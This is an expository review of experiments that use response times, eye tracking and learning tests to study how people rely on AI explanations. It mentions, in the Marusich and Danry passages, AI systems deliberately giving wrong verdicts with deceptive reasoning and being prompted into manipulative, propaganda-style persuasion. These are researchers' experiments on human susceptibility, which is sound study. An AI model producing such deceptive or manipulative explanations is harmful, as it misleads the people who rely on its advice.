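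The workflow also changed what people decided. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. On findings where experts usually agree, the two-step group was slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Answering first seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, though these differences are small. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening an analysis one has just finished takes effort, and they cite research on how hard it is to reverse one's own decisions.

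A short second time is therefore ambiguous. The radiologist may have ignored the AI, or may have studied the X-ray so thoroughly that comparing it with the AI's output took only a moment. The first time can also change if people put less effort into a provisional answer because they know help is coming. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, reduced this problem in a two-step experiment on nutrition by not telling participants which questions would come with advice.

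Even a two-step workflow doesn't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation if both appear together after the first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered before seeing any AI output, again after the prediction and again after the explanation. Timestamps at each stage would show how long people take to respond to the prediction alone and how much time the explanation adds. But in this design people commit to an answer twice before they see the explanation, so it may be less likely to change their minds.

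Other tasks inside a step can also lengthen it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation and, before giving their final answer, had to select the features the AI had highlighted. The time from the advice to the final answer would include the time spent on this task. The task may also have made participants read text they would otherwise have skipped.

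### How long the words take to read

When an explanation is written, the simplest baseline for a response time is the number of words divided by reading speed:

reading time in seconds = 60 × words / words per minute

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. The table applies these speeds to the average lengths of three kinds of language-model output that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues showed to radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

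| Average length | Fast reader (300 words per minute) | Average reader (238) | Slow reader (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 words | 13 s | 16 s | 22 s |
| 189 words | 38 s | 48 s | 65 s |
| 209 words | 42 s | 53 s | 72 s |

Suppose people take 12 seconds to decide when they see only a prediction, and 30 seconds when it comes with a 189-word explanation. Most of them probably skim the explanation, even though the extra 18 seconds might look like a sign of careful thought. An average reader needs 48 seconds to read the explanation, and reading it all in 18 seconds would require a speed of 630 words per minute.

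If the second group instead takes 75 seconds, the explanation has added 63 seconds, 15 more than the baseline. Only those 15 seconds need another cause, such as rereading, checking the text against the case or struggling with a disagreement. A sample of slow readers could also produce most or all of the excess, because the text takes 65 seconds to read at 175 words per minute.

When both groups see text, the baseline should use the difference in length. For example, a 189-word explanation is 126 words longer than a 63-word one, which adds about 32 seconds of reading.

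A difference below the baseline has two other possible causes. Participants may have read part of the text before the clock started, or they may have read every word and then spent less time on the case. The baseline allows a firmer conclusion when times are very short. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who conclude that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed, 189 words take about 11 seconds. Someone who answers 6 seconds after a text of that length appears all at once can't have read all of it properly, though they may have read the first two sentences and found them sufficient. In the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, the median time for the second answer was 5.9 seconds, enough for an average reader to read about 23 words.

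The average reading speed may not suit a particular study. Older people and people who speak English as a second language read more slowly. People also read non-fiction more slowly than fiction (238 words per minute compared with 260) because its words are longer, so medical explanations full of long terms may take even more time to read.

Reading to find a mistake can also take longer. Brysbaert describes older speed tests in which students looked for a word that didn't fit near the end of each short paragraph. First-year students read 212 words per minute on one such test, and students who took another with longer paragraphs in 1978 read 130. Those rates include the time spent marking the word, but the task is probably closer than ordinary reading to what a careful user of AI advice does. At 130 words per minute, 189 words take 87 seconds.

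Researchers can get a better baseline by timing each participant on a neutral passage of similar difficulty before the main task. Charts and heat maps have no standard reading speed, so researchers could time a separate group answering a simple factual question about the same chart, such as which bar is longest.

### When subtracting time reverses a result

A baseline removes the time spent on some known work from a response time by calculation. Researchers can also measure that time in each trial and subtract it, but the result then depends on how they define the work. In an experiment by Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, the choice of definition reversed the comparison between two displays.

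Their 32 participants stood in a real two-floor building and wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view. In each trial they had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. They had to allow one second per metre of walking and 15 seconds for each person in the queue. For example, a machine 30 metres away with three people waiting would take 75 seconds, and a machine 50 metres away with no queue would take 50.

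One display was a flat map of the building. The other, called X-ray, showed the machines and queues at full size in their actual positions, as if visible through the walls. Every participant used both displays, with and without an AI that highlighted one machine but gave no reasons. In each block of eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once.

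The clock ran from the start of the trial until the participant said their choice aloud and the experimenter stopped the timer. People were slower with X-ray by this measure, but they had to turn around to find machines behind them or on another floor, while the map showed all four at once. Liu and colleagues reasoned that nobody can start choosing before they have found two options. Two researchers therefore went through the headset video frame by frame, measured the time each person spent looking for the first two machines, and subtracted it from the total.

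| Average time | X-ray | Map |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, whole trial | 13.03 s | 12.08 s |
| With AI, initial search removed | 11.23 s | 12.08 s |
| Without AI, whole trial | 13.77 s | 11.76 s |

With the AI's help, X-ray was 0.94 seconds slower over the whole trial but 0.85 seconds faster once the researchers subtracted search time, and both differences were statistically significant. Without the AI, X-ray was clearly slower over the whole trial, but the difference was no longer significant after the subtraction.

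The researchers subtracted no search time from the map times, because they considered the search there negligible and couldn't see it on the video. The map times are therefore the same in the first and second rows. If people needed 0.85 seconds to find two machines on the map, which seems quite possible, X-ray had no advantage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest eye tracking, which their headset did not allow. They also accept that people may have been judging the first machine while they looked for the second, in which case the subtraction removed some thinking time as well as search time.

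The 20-second limit also affected the averages, because the researchers dropped trials in which people ran out of time. They dropped 19 of 256 trials with X-ray and AI and 8 of 256 with the map and AI, so more slow trials were missing from the X-ray average.

These details matter because Liu and colleagues use the adjusted times as evidence about thinking. With X-ray and the AI, people scored a median of 0.70 out of 1 for choice quality, compared with 0.88 with the map and the AI. They also accepted poor suggestions about twice as often, 1.41 times per eight trials compared with 0.72. Because the adjusted times were shorter as well, the researchers suggest that X-ray led people to think less analytically. The whole-trial times would not support that reading, since people took longer with X-ray and still chose worse. The evidence of greater overreliance is firmer because it does not depend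 on response times.

In interviews after the experiment, participants described the order in which they worked, which neither set of times could show. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually made their own choice first and then checked it against the AI. With X-ray, people more often described starting from the AI's suggestion. Many participants had in effect turned the one-step workflow into a two-step one, so their recorded times for responding to advice included the time they spent working out their own answer.

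### Clicks and pointer movements

The easiest way to find out what people do during a response time is to record more of their actions. If people have to click to open an explanation, the log shows whether they opened it, when, and for how long. Someone who never opened it can't have checked it, but a person who left it open for 40 seconds may have read it or may have been looking at the case or away from the screen.

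Making people click can also change their behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues found that showing the AI's recommendation only on demand reduced overreliance. Some people who would glance at an explanation already on the screen will skip one that needs a click. A study with a reveal button therefore measures how people use optional explanations, which may differ from how they use ones that are always visible.

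Pointer movements give a more continuous record. A path that runs from the explanation to the row for absences and back suggests that the person is comparing the two, and a path that swings towards Fail before ending on Pass suggests a change of mind. But many people leave the pointer still while they read, so researchers can learn little from a straight path to the button. Covering each part of the page until the pointer is over it gives a clearer record, but it makes every look slower and may discourage people from checking. Phones usually have no pointer to track.

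### Where people look

An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot and take in information. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used one to study 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles, with an AI's prediction on the screen. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, but this time the AI also named the features behind its prediction and outlined them on the image. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

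| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

The average fixation lasted 309 milliseconds, so dermatologists looked for roughly 0.8 seconds longer with the explanation when they agreed with the AI and 1.0 seconds longer when they disagreed. The difference in looking time between disagreeing and agreeing was larger, at about 1.7 seconds when the screen showed only the prediction.

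Chanda and colleagues think the extra fixations reflect greater mental effort, and suggest that dermatologists examine a case more deeply when they disagree with the AI. That fits the earlier finding that people slow down when two answers conflict. But difficult lesions probably cause both more looking and more disagreement, and the comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty. Dermatologists also saw the explanations only in the second session, so practice or a different level of care could account for some of the change. Chanda and colleagues point out that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

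The number of fixations recorded differed greatly between devices. Fifty-one of the dermatologists used their own webcams, and 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker. When dermatologists saw only the prediction and agreed with it, the webcams recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and the dedicated device 19.4. Both devices recorded more fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the AI, so a webcam may be good enough to compare conditions within one study, but raw counts from different devices are not comparable.

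Total decision time also doesn't show which part of the screen people looked at. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) divided the screen into areas for the AI's advice, violations of scheduling rules and the shift plans. The advice area took up a median of 18.8% of participants' looking time when it held only advice and 23.7% when it also held explanations (adjusted p = 0.037). People evidently looked at the explanations, but the increase doesn't show that they considered the advice more carefully, because an area with more text takes longer to read. An area's share of looking time can also rise while the seconds spent on it fall, if the whole decision gets faster, so researchers should report both.

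For a study of reliance, the most useful eye-tracking record is probably the order in which people look at different areas of the screen. Someone who reads that a student has never failed a class and then looks at the table row for failed classes is likely checking the claim. Response time alone would not distinguish this person from someone who took just as long but never looked at the table.

### What people learn

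Researchers can also test people afterwards on what the explanation said. Gajos and Mamykina argue that people learn from advice only if they process it thoughtfully, so they used learning as an indirect measure of engagement. In three experiments, participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre.

Each experiment covered eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, with three questions on each. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with one of several kinds of help, and the third, without help, tested what they had learned. The learning score compares the share of correct answers before and after. When people improve, the score is

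(after − before) / (1 − before)

For example, someone who goes from 50% to 70% correct has gained 20 of a possible 50 points and scores 0.4. Every participant had the AI's help on some facts. On the rest, they answered alone and then learned whether they were right, with an explanation for some facts and without one for others.

| AI help on the second question | Learning with AI help | Learning from "right or wrong" only | Learning from "right or wrong" plus explanation |
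|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But when the AI recommended a meal, people learned no more than from being told whether they were right, even if they had answered first. When the AI gave only the fact about avocados and left the choice to them, they learned about as much as from feedback with an explanation. A replication with new participants gave the same pattern.

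The two-step result is the most relevant to response times. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance because people think harder about what they already know and stick to it, not because they study the advice more closely. If so, people in a two-step study could take longer overall because they work more on the first answer, without paying any more attention to the explanation.

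Learning is also an imperfect measure of checking. A dietitian who already knew a claim about avocados could check it carefully and learn nothing. The AI in these experiments was always right, so the results do not show whether the people who learned more would have caught its mistakes. The learning scores are averages over several questions for each kind of help, so they don't show which quick acceptances were unchecked. Gajos and Mamykina used response times only to look for outliers, repeating their analysis without anyone who had spent more than a minute on a question. With the same design, researchers could test whether people who spent longer on an explanation remembered more of it.

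## How persuasive narratives change response time

Persuasive wording may slow people down without making them follow an AI more often. The main evidence is an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which people predicted students' results or adults' incomes with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers recruited four groups of 40 people for each task. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other three also saw explanations, which were neutral in one group, persuasive in another and extreme in the third.

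One record in the income task describes a 28-year-old married executive who has a college degree, works 28 hours a week and made about $32,000 in capital gains last year. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000, and participants had to decide whether she did.

The paper prints one school text and one income text in each style, with these approximate lengths:

| Style | What the prompt asked for | A few words from the school text | School text | Income text |
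|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An explanation | "several positive indicators" | 190 words | 185 words |
| Persuasive | A brief explanation in "a persuasive style" | "poised for success" | 120 words | 195 words |
| Extreme | A brief explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" | "would be a baseless attack" | 180 words | 245 words |

The extreme texts differ from the neutral ones in more than persuasiveness. The extreme income text begins "Ladies and gentlemen" and describes the woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that making the texts more persuasive also made the language exaggerated and manipulative, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The layout also differs, since the neutral income text is a numbered list with headings such as Occupation and Education, which match rows of the table,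 while the extreme version is a speech.

GPT-4o's prediction changed with the prompt for 3 of 58 student records and 2 of 58 income records. The researchers left those records out, so each remaining record had the same prediction whatever the style of the explanation.

GPT-4o was an old model when the paper appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the styles, but they didn't test the new texts on people.

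### Planned and exploratory results

Marusich and colleagues pre-registered three hypotheses, putting them on record in advance. They expected more forceful wording to increase reliance, reduce accuracy and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. They had no hypothesis about response time, which they analyzed only afterwards.

| Measure | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pre-registered | No significant difference between styles, F(3, 312) = 0.91, p = 0.44 |
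| Reliance | Pre-registered | Significant difference, F(3, 312) = 3.15, p = 0.03, highest with neutral text |
| Link between confidence and accuracy | Pre-registered | No evidence that style mattered |
| Reliance on right and wrong predictions | Exploratory | Smaller gap between the two with explanations |
| Response time | Exploratory | Significant difference, F(3, 312) = 3.00, p = 0.03, slowest with extreme text |
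| Participants who were more accurate than the AI | Exploratory | 30% with the prediction alone, 31% neutral, 23% persuasive, 24% extreme; no significant difference |

The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation among people in the same group. If the styles had no effect, it would usually be close to 1.

Contrary to the hypothesis, reliance did not increase as explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was smaller with the persuasive style and not statistically significant, and reliance was lower still with the extreme style. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found the extreme texts convincing.

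It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. With two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p·R + (1 − p)·(1 − W)

where p is the AI's accuracy, R is how often the person follows right predictions and W is how often they follow wrong ones. As an invented example, take an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, as GPT-4o roughly was on the student records. If an explanation raises R from 80% to 84% and W from 50% to 58%, overall reliance goes up from 70% to 75%. Accuracy stays at 70%, and discernment falls from 30 points to 26.

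The researchers describe such a pattern. The explanation groups followed wrong predictions more often than the group that saw only the prediction, and the increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions. This is weaker evidence than the overall reliance result because the researchers describe it from a chart and report no significance test. An equal increase in both rates would also fit the accuracy result. If R and W both rose by 5 points, accuracy would improve by less than 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

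The style of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in response time between participants (partial eta squared = 0.03). Pairwise tests showed that the difference came from the extreme group. Marusich and colleagues give the average times only in a chart, but the F value allows a rough estimate of the effect's size. If the other three groups had the same average, an F of 3.00 would mean that the extreme group's average time was about 0.39 standard deviations longer. The standard deviation here measures how much average times vary among participants in the same group. If the data were also bell-shaped, a random person who saw extreme texts would be slower than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if style made no difference. Real response times are more lopsided, so the 61% is only a rough guide.

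The slowdown is modest and not yet established, since it comes from an unplanned analysis with a p-value not far below 0.05. It is also hard to measure by comparing different people, because some are much slower than others whatever they read. The result is a reason to run an experiment in which each person sees every style, which could remove most of that variation.

### What the clock included

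The timer for the explanation groups started only after the last word appeared, so the speed at which the words appeared matters. The interval between words was 0 milliseconds 75% of the time and 250 milliseconds otherwise. If the program drew a new interval for each word, the average was 62.5 milliseconds, or 960 words per minute, about four times the average adult's reading speed.

An average reader who started at the first word of a 190-word explanation would have read about 47 words by the time the last word appeared. Reading the remaining 143 words would take another 36 seconds, all of which would count as response time.

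Many participants probably didn't read every explanation in full. Most finished the whole experiment within 20 minutes, including the instructions and questionnaires, but reading 26 explanations of 190 words each at an average pace would take nearly 21 minutes alone. The researchers chose the gradual display partly to discourage skimming, but it seems unlikely to have prevented it. Participants must have differed in how much they had left to read when the timer started.

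The paper's description could also mean that the program drew one interval for each explanation. If so, three-quarters of the explanations appeared all at once, and the recorded time included all the reading. The rest appeared at 240 words per minute, close to normal reading speed, so an average reader would have finished reading at about the time the timer started. The same person's times could then differ by more than 45 seconds between two trials for a reason unrelated to the case or the style.

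The group that saw only the prediction had to study the table with the timer already running, while the other groups could study it while the explanation was appearing. The invented example in the next table shows how much this can matter. Everyone spends 10 seconds studying the table and 3 seconds choosing, and the explanation takes 12 seconds to appear.

| Participant | Total time | Measured time |
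|---|---|---|
| Sees only the prediction | 13 s | 13 s |
| Gets an explanation and ignores it | 13 s | 1 s |
| Gets an explanation and reads 80 words of it | 33 s | 21 s |

The first two participants do the same work, but the second appears to be 12 seconds faster. The third takes 20 seconds longer than the first, but the timer shows a difference of only 8 seconds.

The timer understates how much working time an explanation adds, because it omits about 12 seconds of display in the explanation groups and includes more of the time spent working on the table in the comparison group. It also overstates how carefully people in the explanation groups weigh the advice, because the time they spend finishing their reading looks like deliberation.

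The fairest comparison is between the extreme and neutral groups, since both had the same timer and the same kind of display. The timer therefore can't explain why the extreme group was slower, but differences in reading could.

### Why the extreme style may have slowed people down

The extreme texts may have given people more to read after the timer started. In the income example, the extreme text is about 60 words longer than the neutral one. An average reader needs about 15 seconds to read those words, but they add only about 4 seconds to the display, so about 11 extra seconds would fall into the measured time. But in the school example, the extreme text is slightly shorter. Marusich and colleagues report that average length and reading difficulty were fairly similar across styles, and doubt that either explains the differences between groups.

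People may still have read a larger share of the extreme texts. Someone who skims a dull numbered list might read a speech about a sword of triumph to the end, out of amusement or disbelief. Without headings, they would also find it harder to pick out the facts. The extra seconds would then reflect interest or searching, and the person might not weigh the prediction any more carefully. If novelty was the cause, the slowdown should shrink over the 20 trials as people got used to the style.

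A second possibility is that the style made people suspicious, so they went back to the table to check. This would fit the lower reliance in the extreme group. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support. Its 1,192 participants rated whether statements were true on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One false headline announced a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the AI supported it by describing a planned bus tour, which wouldn't show that the event was real.

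Danry and colleagues found that participants believed a false headline less when the reasons given for it didn't logically support it, by about 0.35 points (p = 0.02). The effect wasn't significant for true headlines or false trivia statements. These results are about beliefs, so they show that people sometimes discount a bad argument, but not that doing so takes them longer. On average, the deceptive explanations still raised belief in false headlines more than a verdict alone did.

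Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues had another reason to become suspicious. The feedback after each trial in the school task would fairly often have shown them that a student who was "destined to pass" had failed. If they learned distrust this way, the slowdown should grow over the 20 trials, whereas a slowdown caused by novelty should shrink.

Suspicion fits the other results less well. People who go back to check the table should get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But accuracy was no higher with extreme explanations, and discernment seemed weaker with explanations than without them. Participants may have distrusted the text without finding anything helpful in the table, or they may have rejected some predictions just because they disliked the tone.

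A third possible explanation for slower responses is that the narrative conflicts with the facts of the case, since people tend to slow down when two possible answers compete. The extreme texts present even unfavourable facts favourably. The executive's 28-hour week, which might suggest a lower income, becomes "a strategic choice". A participant who thinks that short hours mean less pay has to weigh that belief against the text. The neutral text also explains the short hours away, but less forcefully.

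If conflict was the cause, the extreme style should slow people mainly on cases where the facts seem to contradict the prediction, and make little difference on a record with only good signs. The published results don't show whether this happened, because Marusich and colleagues report response times by task and style without separating right predictions from wrong ones. They have made the participants' data public, so other researchers could check.

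Finally, a few very slow participants could have produced much of the difference. The confidence intervals around the average times were very wide for the persuasive and extreme styles. If one person in a group of 40 averages two minutes per answer and the others average 15 seconds, that person raises the group's average by 2.6 seconds. The researchers dropped trials far above each participant's own average, which removes isolated interruptions but not people who were slow throughout. Some people may answer messages or watch television during an online experiment, and random assignment doesn't guarantee that a few such people will be spread evenly across the groups.

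A few slow participants could still reflect a real effect, however. The extreme style might have barely affected most people but led a minority to check every claim. Comparing medians would help. If the typical participant was no slower with extreme texts, the average would poorly describe how the style affects people.

Unfinished reading and a few very slow participants seem to be the simplest explanations. The extreme group was slower but not measurably more accurate. In the drift-diffusion model, that pattern fits extra reading better than extra caution. The evidence isn't decisive, because the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy, and checking a table helps little when the facts in it don't determine the answer.

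The most forceful style produced the slowest responses, and that group was no more accurate than the others. These results fit poorly with the popular views that persuasive text leads people to accept advice quickly and that slow responses indicate careful judgment. Reliance was highest in the neutral group, which was not the slowest. These are comparisons between group averages, and individual decisions within a group could follow a different pattern.

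### Other experiments that timed narratives

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) timed 68 members of the public as they acted as bank employees and answered eight questions about a model that assessed loan applicants. Four questions came with a SHAP plot, a chart of how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the model's score. The other four came with a story that GPT-4 had written from the same kind of numbers.

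People took about a minute per question in both formats. They were 10.6% slower with stories, or roughly six seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stories helped with some questions:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the model's reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two facts affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
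| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The difference on the third question could be chance. The difference on the first is very large, but GPT-4 was prompted to end each story with a summary, so participants asked to choose a summary had probably just read something close to the right answer. For a fourth question, participants chose the credit decision they would make themselves. They agreed with the model 44.1% of the time in both formats, so the stories seem to have helped them understand the model without making them more likely to agree with it.

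When participants compared the formats, 72.1% also judged the stories to be quicker, although average response times were slightly longer with stories. Some people may have found connected prose easier to follow and mistaken that for speed. Asking people how fast an explanation feels therefore can't replace measuring their response times.

Martens and colleagues also tested whether people who took longer answered more accurately. The coefficient per second was almost the same for stories (0.00059) and plots (0.00061), but the estimate for plots was less certain, and only the relationship for stories was significant. They concluded that time spent on a narrative improves decisions while time spent on a plot may only confuse people, but the estimates don't support this contrast.

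Both relationships are also tiny. In this type of model, a coefficient of 0.00059 means that an extra minute goes with about a 3.6% relative increase in correct answers, for example from 60% to a little over 62%. The six extra seconds spent on stories would correspond to a relative increase of less than half a percent, so the stories' large advantage on the first question must have come from their content rather than the extra time. The relationship may not be causal, since more conscientious participants could have been both slower and more accurate.

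In another experiment, Martens and colleagues showed people pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. The 82 participants first wrote their own explanation of the mistake and then compared it with one from GPT-4. Writing took an average of 68 seconds, and judging the AI's explanation took 5. In 75.4% of cases, people found the AI's version at least as convincing as their own.

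The researchers present this as a large gain in speed, which is fair if the goal is to produce explanations. It doesn't show that people understood the mistake 13 times faster, because they had already thought about the picture for more than a minute when they saw the AI's explanation. Five seconds is also less time than an average reader needs for two of the AI explanations printed in the paper, which have 25 and 33 words and take about 6 and 8 seconds to read. Unless timing started after people had begun reading, many of them must have judged an explanation without finishing it. The example shows how quickly people can accept a plausible story, but they had little reason to be careful, since nothing depended on their answer.

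### Experiments that leave time out

Larger experiments have found that narratives make people more likely to accept wrong predictions, but the experiments don't show whether people accept them faster. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with an AI's help. Participants accepted more wrong predictions when they saw a heat map with a GPT-4o narrative than when they saw the heat map alone. The results cover agreement, confidence and accuracy.

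Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 people without medical training tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a language-model explanation and by 8.6 points with only the prediction and the model's confidence. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 points without it. The researchers think that a fluent story takes less effort to accept than a heat map or a set of similar images. Response times could help test that idea, since easier acceptance should usually be faster once reading time is taken into account. But in their main results, Xu and colleagues used decision time only as a statistical control when comparing people who saw the AI's advice first with people who made their own diagnosis first.

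Controlling for decision time can also hide part of an explanation's effect. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI. The advantage was 4.6 points after the researchers adjusted for decision time and the lengths of the AI's text and the doctors' answers. If the explanations helped partly because doctors spent longer on the case, adjusting for time removes some of the benefit the researchers wanted to measure. The analysis adjusted for all three factors at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from extra time.

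## When explanations add time and when they save it

An explanation adds time to a decision when it is extra material to check, and saves time when it replaces work the person would otherwise do. The net change is

change in response time = e − r

where e is the time the person spends on the explanation and r is the time it takes off the rest of the decision. Suppose someone needs 60 seconds to read a document and judge whether an AI's answer matches it. If they read a 20-second explanation and then the whole document, they take 80 seconds. If the explanation lets them stop after a third of the document, they take 40.

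### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues think overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of solving a task or checking the AI's answer against the risk of accepting an error. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, and they argue that the explanations in many earlier experiments didn't. For instance, when an AI lists the calories in each ingredient of a meal, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

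To vary the effort directly, the researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. They simulated an AI that suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake. The written directions took more effort to check because people had to follow them across the maze one step at a time.

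| What changed | Maze size (squares) | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, suggestion only | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Written directions instead of highlighted route | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Rose |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | Fell |

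Overreliance was about the same with written directions as with the suggestion alone. But when the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

In another experiment, people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort.

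These results support the account, with one exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected the highlighted route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. The account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be, so either result could fit it. Mazes are also a favourable case because the route contains everything a person needs to prove the answer wrong, which is rarely true of a heat map or a chart of important features.

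The hypotheses in these experiments were about overreliance and the value of explanations, not response time. The account doesn't imply that checking will make people slower or faster on average, because that depends on what they were doing before. Suppose that solving a large maze alone takes 90 seconds, checking a highlighted route takes 20 and accepting the suggestion unchecked takes 5. The table compares two invented groups who behave differently without the highlighted route but the same way with it.

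| | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check the route | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent group, no route | 50% | 50% | – | 47.5 s |
| Hasty group, no route | 90% | 10% | – | 13.5 s |
| Either group, with the route | 20% | – | 80% | 17 s |

The route saves the diligent group 30.5 seconds and adds 3.5 seconds for the hasty group, although unchecked acceptance falls in both. A researcher who treated longer times as a sign of better checking would wrongly conclude that the diligent group's checking had got worse.

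### Explanations on top of the case

In medical imaging, an explanation usually adds to what the clinician has to review, because they still have to look at the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to judge 80 X-rays each. Each image came with a short patient history and one finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

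Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions. The heat map marked the regions that had influenced the AI, and the text explanation described the evidence in the style of a radiology report. Timing started when the case appeared and ended when the participant answered.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Average time | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 s | – |
| Heat map | 39.6 s | 3.6 s |
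| Text | 42.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Heat map and text | 43.1 s | 7.1 s |

All the differences are significant except the one between text alone and text with a heat map. An average reader can read 27 words in 6.8 seconds, so reading could account for most or all of the time the text added. Spillner and colleagues found a similar order in their dropout study, where highlighting almost doubled the time for the second answer and text quadrupled it. Clinicians in the X-ray study also had to rate how useful each explanation was, and if they did this before submitting their answer, the rating accounts for some of the added time.

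Showing both explanations together added 7.1 seconds, about three less than the 10.4 it would have added if people had spent as long on each as they did when it appeared alone. They may have saved time by glancing only at the parts of the heat map that the text mentioned, or by searching less of the X-ray.

The benefit of the extra time depended on the explanation's format. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were most easily misled when the suggestion was wrong but the text was fairly accurate about the image, and were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than participants who saw no explanation. Some of the study's comparisons lose significance after correction for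 multiple testing, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Participants took almost the same time with text alone (42.8 seconds) as with text and a heat map (43.1 seconds), but the two led to different amounts of overreliance. Someone who saw only the response times would have judged participants equally careful with both. Participants' opinions would not have helped either, since on average they ranked the text-only AI highest of the four.

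### Whether the extra time goes on checking

Kayser and colleagues could test whether clinicians spent the added time looking for errors, because three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was on a seven-point scale. The correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on response time, and neither did whether the participant was right or agreed with the AI. If clinicians had been comparing the explanations with the X-rays, good and bad explanations should have taken different amounts of time. A mismatch should usually take longer to resolve, though an obvious mistake might save time if it let clinicians dismiss the explanation at once.

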